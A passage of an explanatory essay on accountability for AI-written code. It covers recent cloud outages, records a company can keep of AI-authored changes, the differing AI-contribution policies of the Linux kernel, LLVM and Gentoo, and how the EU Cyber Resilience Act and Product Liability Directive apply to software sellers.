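Even now that AI writes so much code, a large outage can have other causes. In October 2025, a failure of DynamoDB, an Amazon database service, spread through much of AWS. Hall explains that two automated processes that manage network addresses interfered with each other and erased the service's address for a whole region. Amazon's published explanation was a fault in this automation, not AI-written code.

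After its November 2026 outage, Microsoft said in a statement on 13 November that the problem was "not related to cyber or AI / agents", as quoted in Windows Central's *"We are deeply sorry" Microsoft apologizes for major outage* (2026). The statement is good evidence that no agent took a wrong action on the day of the outage, but weaker evidence about who wrote the faulty fix, because Microsoft was then blaming a network upgrade and did not publicly explain the July bug until three days later. Woodruff treats the fix as human-written and properly reviewed, which goes further than Microsoft's statement.

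Woodruff believes that AI code nobody has read will cause large outages, but concedes that nobody can point to one it has definitely caused. Smaller failures are better documented, such as the crashes that Liu and colleagues traced to commits signed by AI tools. The lack of a confirmed large outage is only mildly reassuring, because companies rarely publish who or what wrote a faulty line and may not know.

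A company can do better with its own incidents if it records, for every change, whether an agent wrote it, whether a person read it and how risky it seemed. After an incident, it can add which change was responsible and which check should have caught it. It needs records of the changes that didn't fail as well, to compare AI's share of the failures with its share of the code. If AI wrote 70% of the changes behind last year's incidents, that is more than its share at a company where AI writes 40% of the code, but less than its share at one where it writes 90%.

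### Who answers for the code in open-source projects

Open-source projects often receive changes from strangers, and they have to decide in public who is responsible for each change. The Linux kernel, LLVM and Gentoo have each reached a different answer.

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, accepts AI-assisted code if a person takes responsibility for it. Every contribution already needs a "Signed-off-by" line, in which someone certifies that they have the right to submit the code. The kernel's documentation forbids AI agents from adding that line, because only a person can make a legal declaration. The person who signs must review the generated code, make sure its licence is compatible and take full responsibility for it. Contributors should also name the AI tool in an "Assisted-by" line.

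LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, adopted a "human in the loop" policy in early 2026. Contributors must read everything a model wrote before asking anyone else to review it, and must be able to answer questions about it. They should label contributions that contain a lot of generated material. Agents may not post in the project's discussions without a person's approval. The policy is mainly meant to save reviewers' time. LLVM also bars people from using AI on "good first issues", easy tasks set aside to help newcomers learn.

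Gentoo, a version of Linux that volunteers maintain, bans all AI-assisted contributions. Its council approved the ban in April 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethics. Models learn from other people's code, so contributors may not be able to promise that no one else holds rights to the output. The council also worried about plausible but wrong material, and about the energy and data that AI companies use. It agreed to reconsider if a tool appeared without these problems.

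Gentoo's ban on AI-generated code applies only to contributions to Gentoo itself, not to the software it distributes, so its users still run a Linux kernel whose maintainers accept AI-assisted code. Gentoo also relies on contributors' honesty to enforce the ban, because no one can reliably tell whether code came from a chatbot.

The quality argument has weakened since 2024 as models have improved, but the copyright argument doesn't depend on model quality. For most companies, the kernel's rule is the easiest to copy. It makes someone responsible for each change and keeps the record of AI use that an investigation would need later. But a signature doesn't prove that the person understood the code. LLVM's requirement that contributors answer questions about their code is a better test of understanding.

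### What EU law requires of those who sell software

Two recent EU laws make companies responsible for the software they sell. Neither has a separate standard for code that a model wrote.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, from phone apps to smart locks. It also covers the online services that a product needs to work, but generally not ordinary websites or software that people only use online. It excludes open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, though organisations that support such projects for commercial use have some lighter duties.

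The Act takes effect in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting in their products, including products already on the market. They must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning about it, fuller details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix.

The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess security risks, ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings, and keep a list of their components. They must also provide security updates for as long as people can be expected to use the product, normally at least five years. Fines for breaching the central duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

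The manufacturer is whoever develops the product, or has it developed, and sells it under their own name. A company that has an agent write its app is in the same position as one that hires a contractor. Manufacturers must also take care when they use other people's components, including packages an agent picked. The duty to provide updates makes maintainability a legal matter as well as a financial one. A company that can't repair its code without a particular model runs the risk, for five years, that the model will be unavailable or unable to make the repair.

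The new Product Liability Directive covers compensation for people harmed by defective products. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for EU countries to put it into national law. It explicitly counts software as a product, including software used online, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

Liability under the directive is strict. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the company was careless. If a heating app's faulty update burns out a boiler and floods a house, it makes no difference whether the company tested the update thoroughly, or whether a person or a model wrote it. The company can't exclude this liability in its terms of use.

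The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that people don't use for work. Only individuals can claim. A family whose photos an app deletes might have a case, but a business that loses its customer records would have to rely on its contract or on other law. So would the customer whom the web shop charges twice, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses.

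A manufacturer can escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although countries may restrict this defence. The test is what anyone could have discovered, so a company cannot rely on the defence merely because nobody there had read the code. The defence is unlikely to cover a missing access rule that an AI audit finds in 39 minutes.

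Records also matter in court. Judges can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume the product was defective if it doesn't. They can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult for the injured person to prove and the claim is likely to be right. A company can answer a claim more easily if it has kept its specification, test results and release history than if its only explanation was in a deleted conversation with an AI agent.

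It is less clear whether an injured person could also sue the company behind the coding tool. The directive makes the manufacturers of defective components liable alongside the maker of the finished product, but code that a customer requested, changed and built into an app doesn't clearly count as a component supplied by the AI company. Courts have yet to apply the directive to such a case. Until they do, anyone who sells an app built with a service such as Lovable would be safer assuming that they are its manufacturer, even if they can't read its code.
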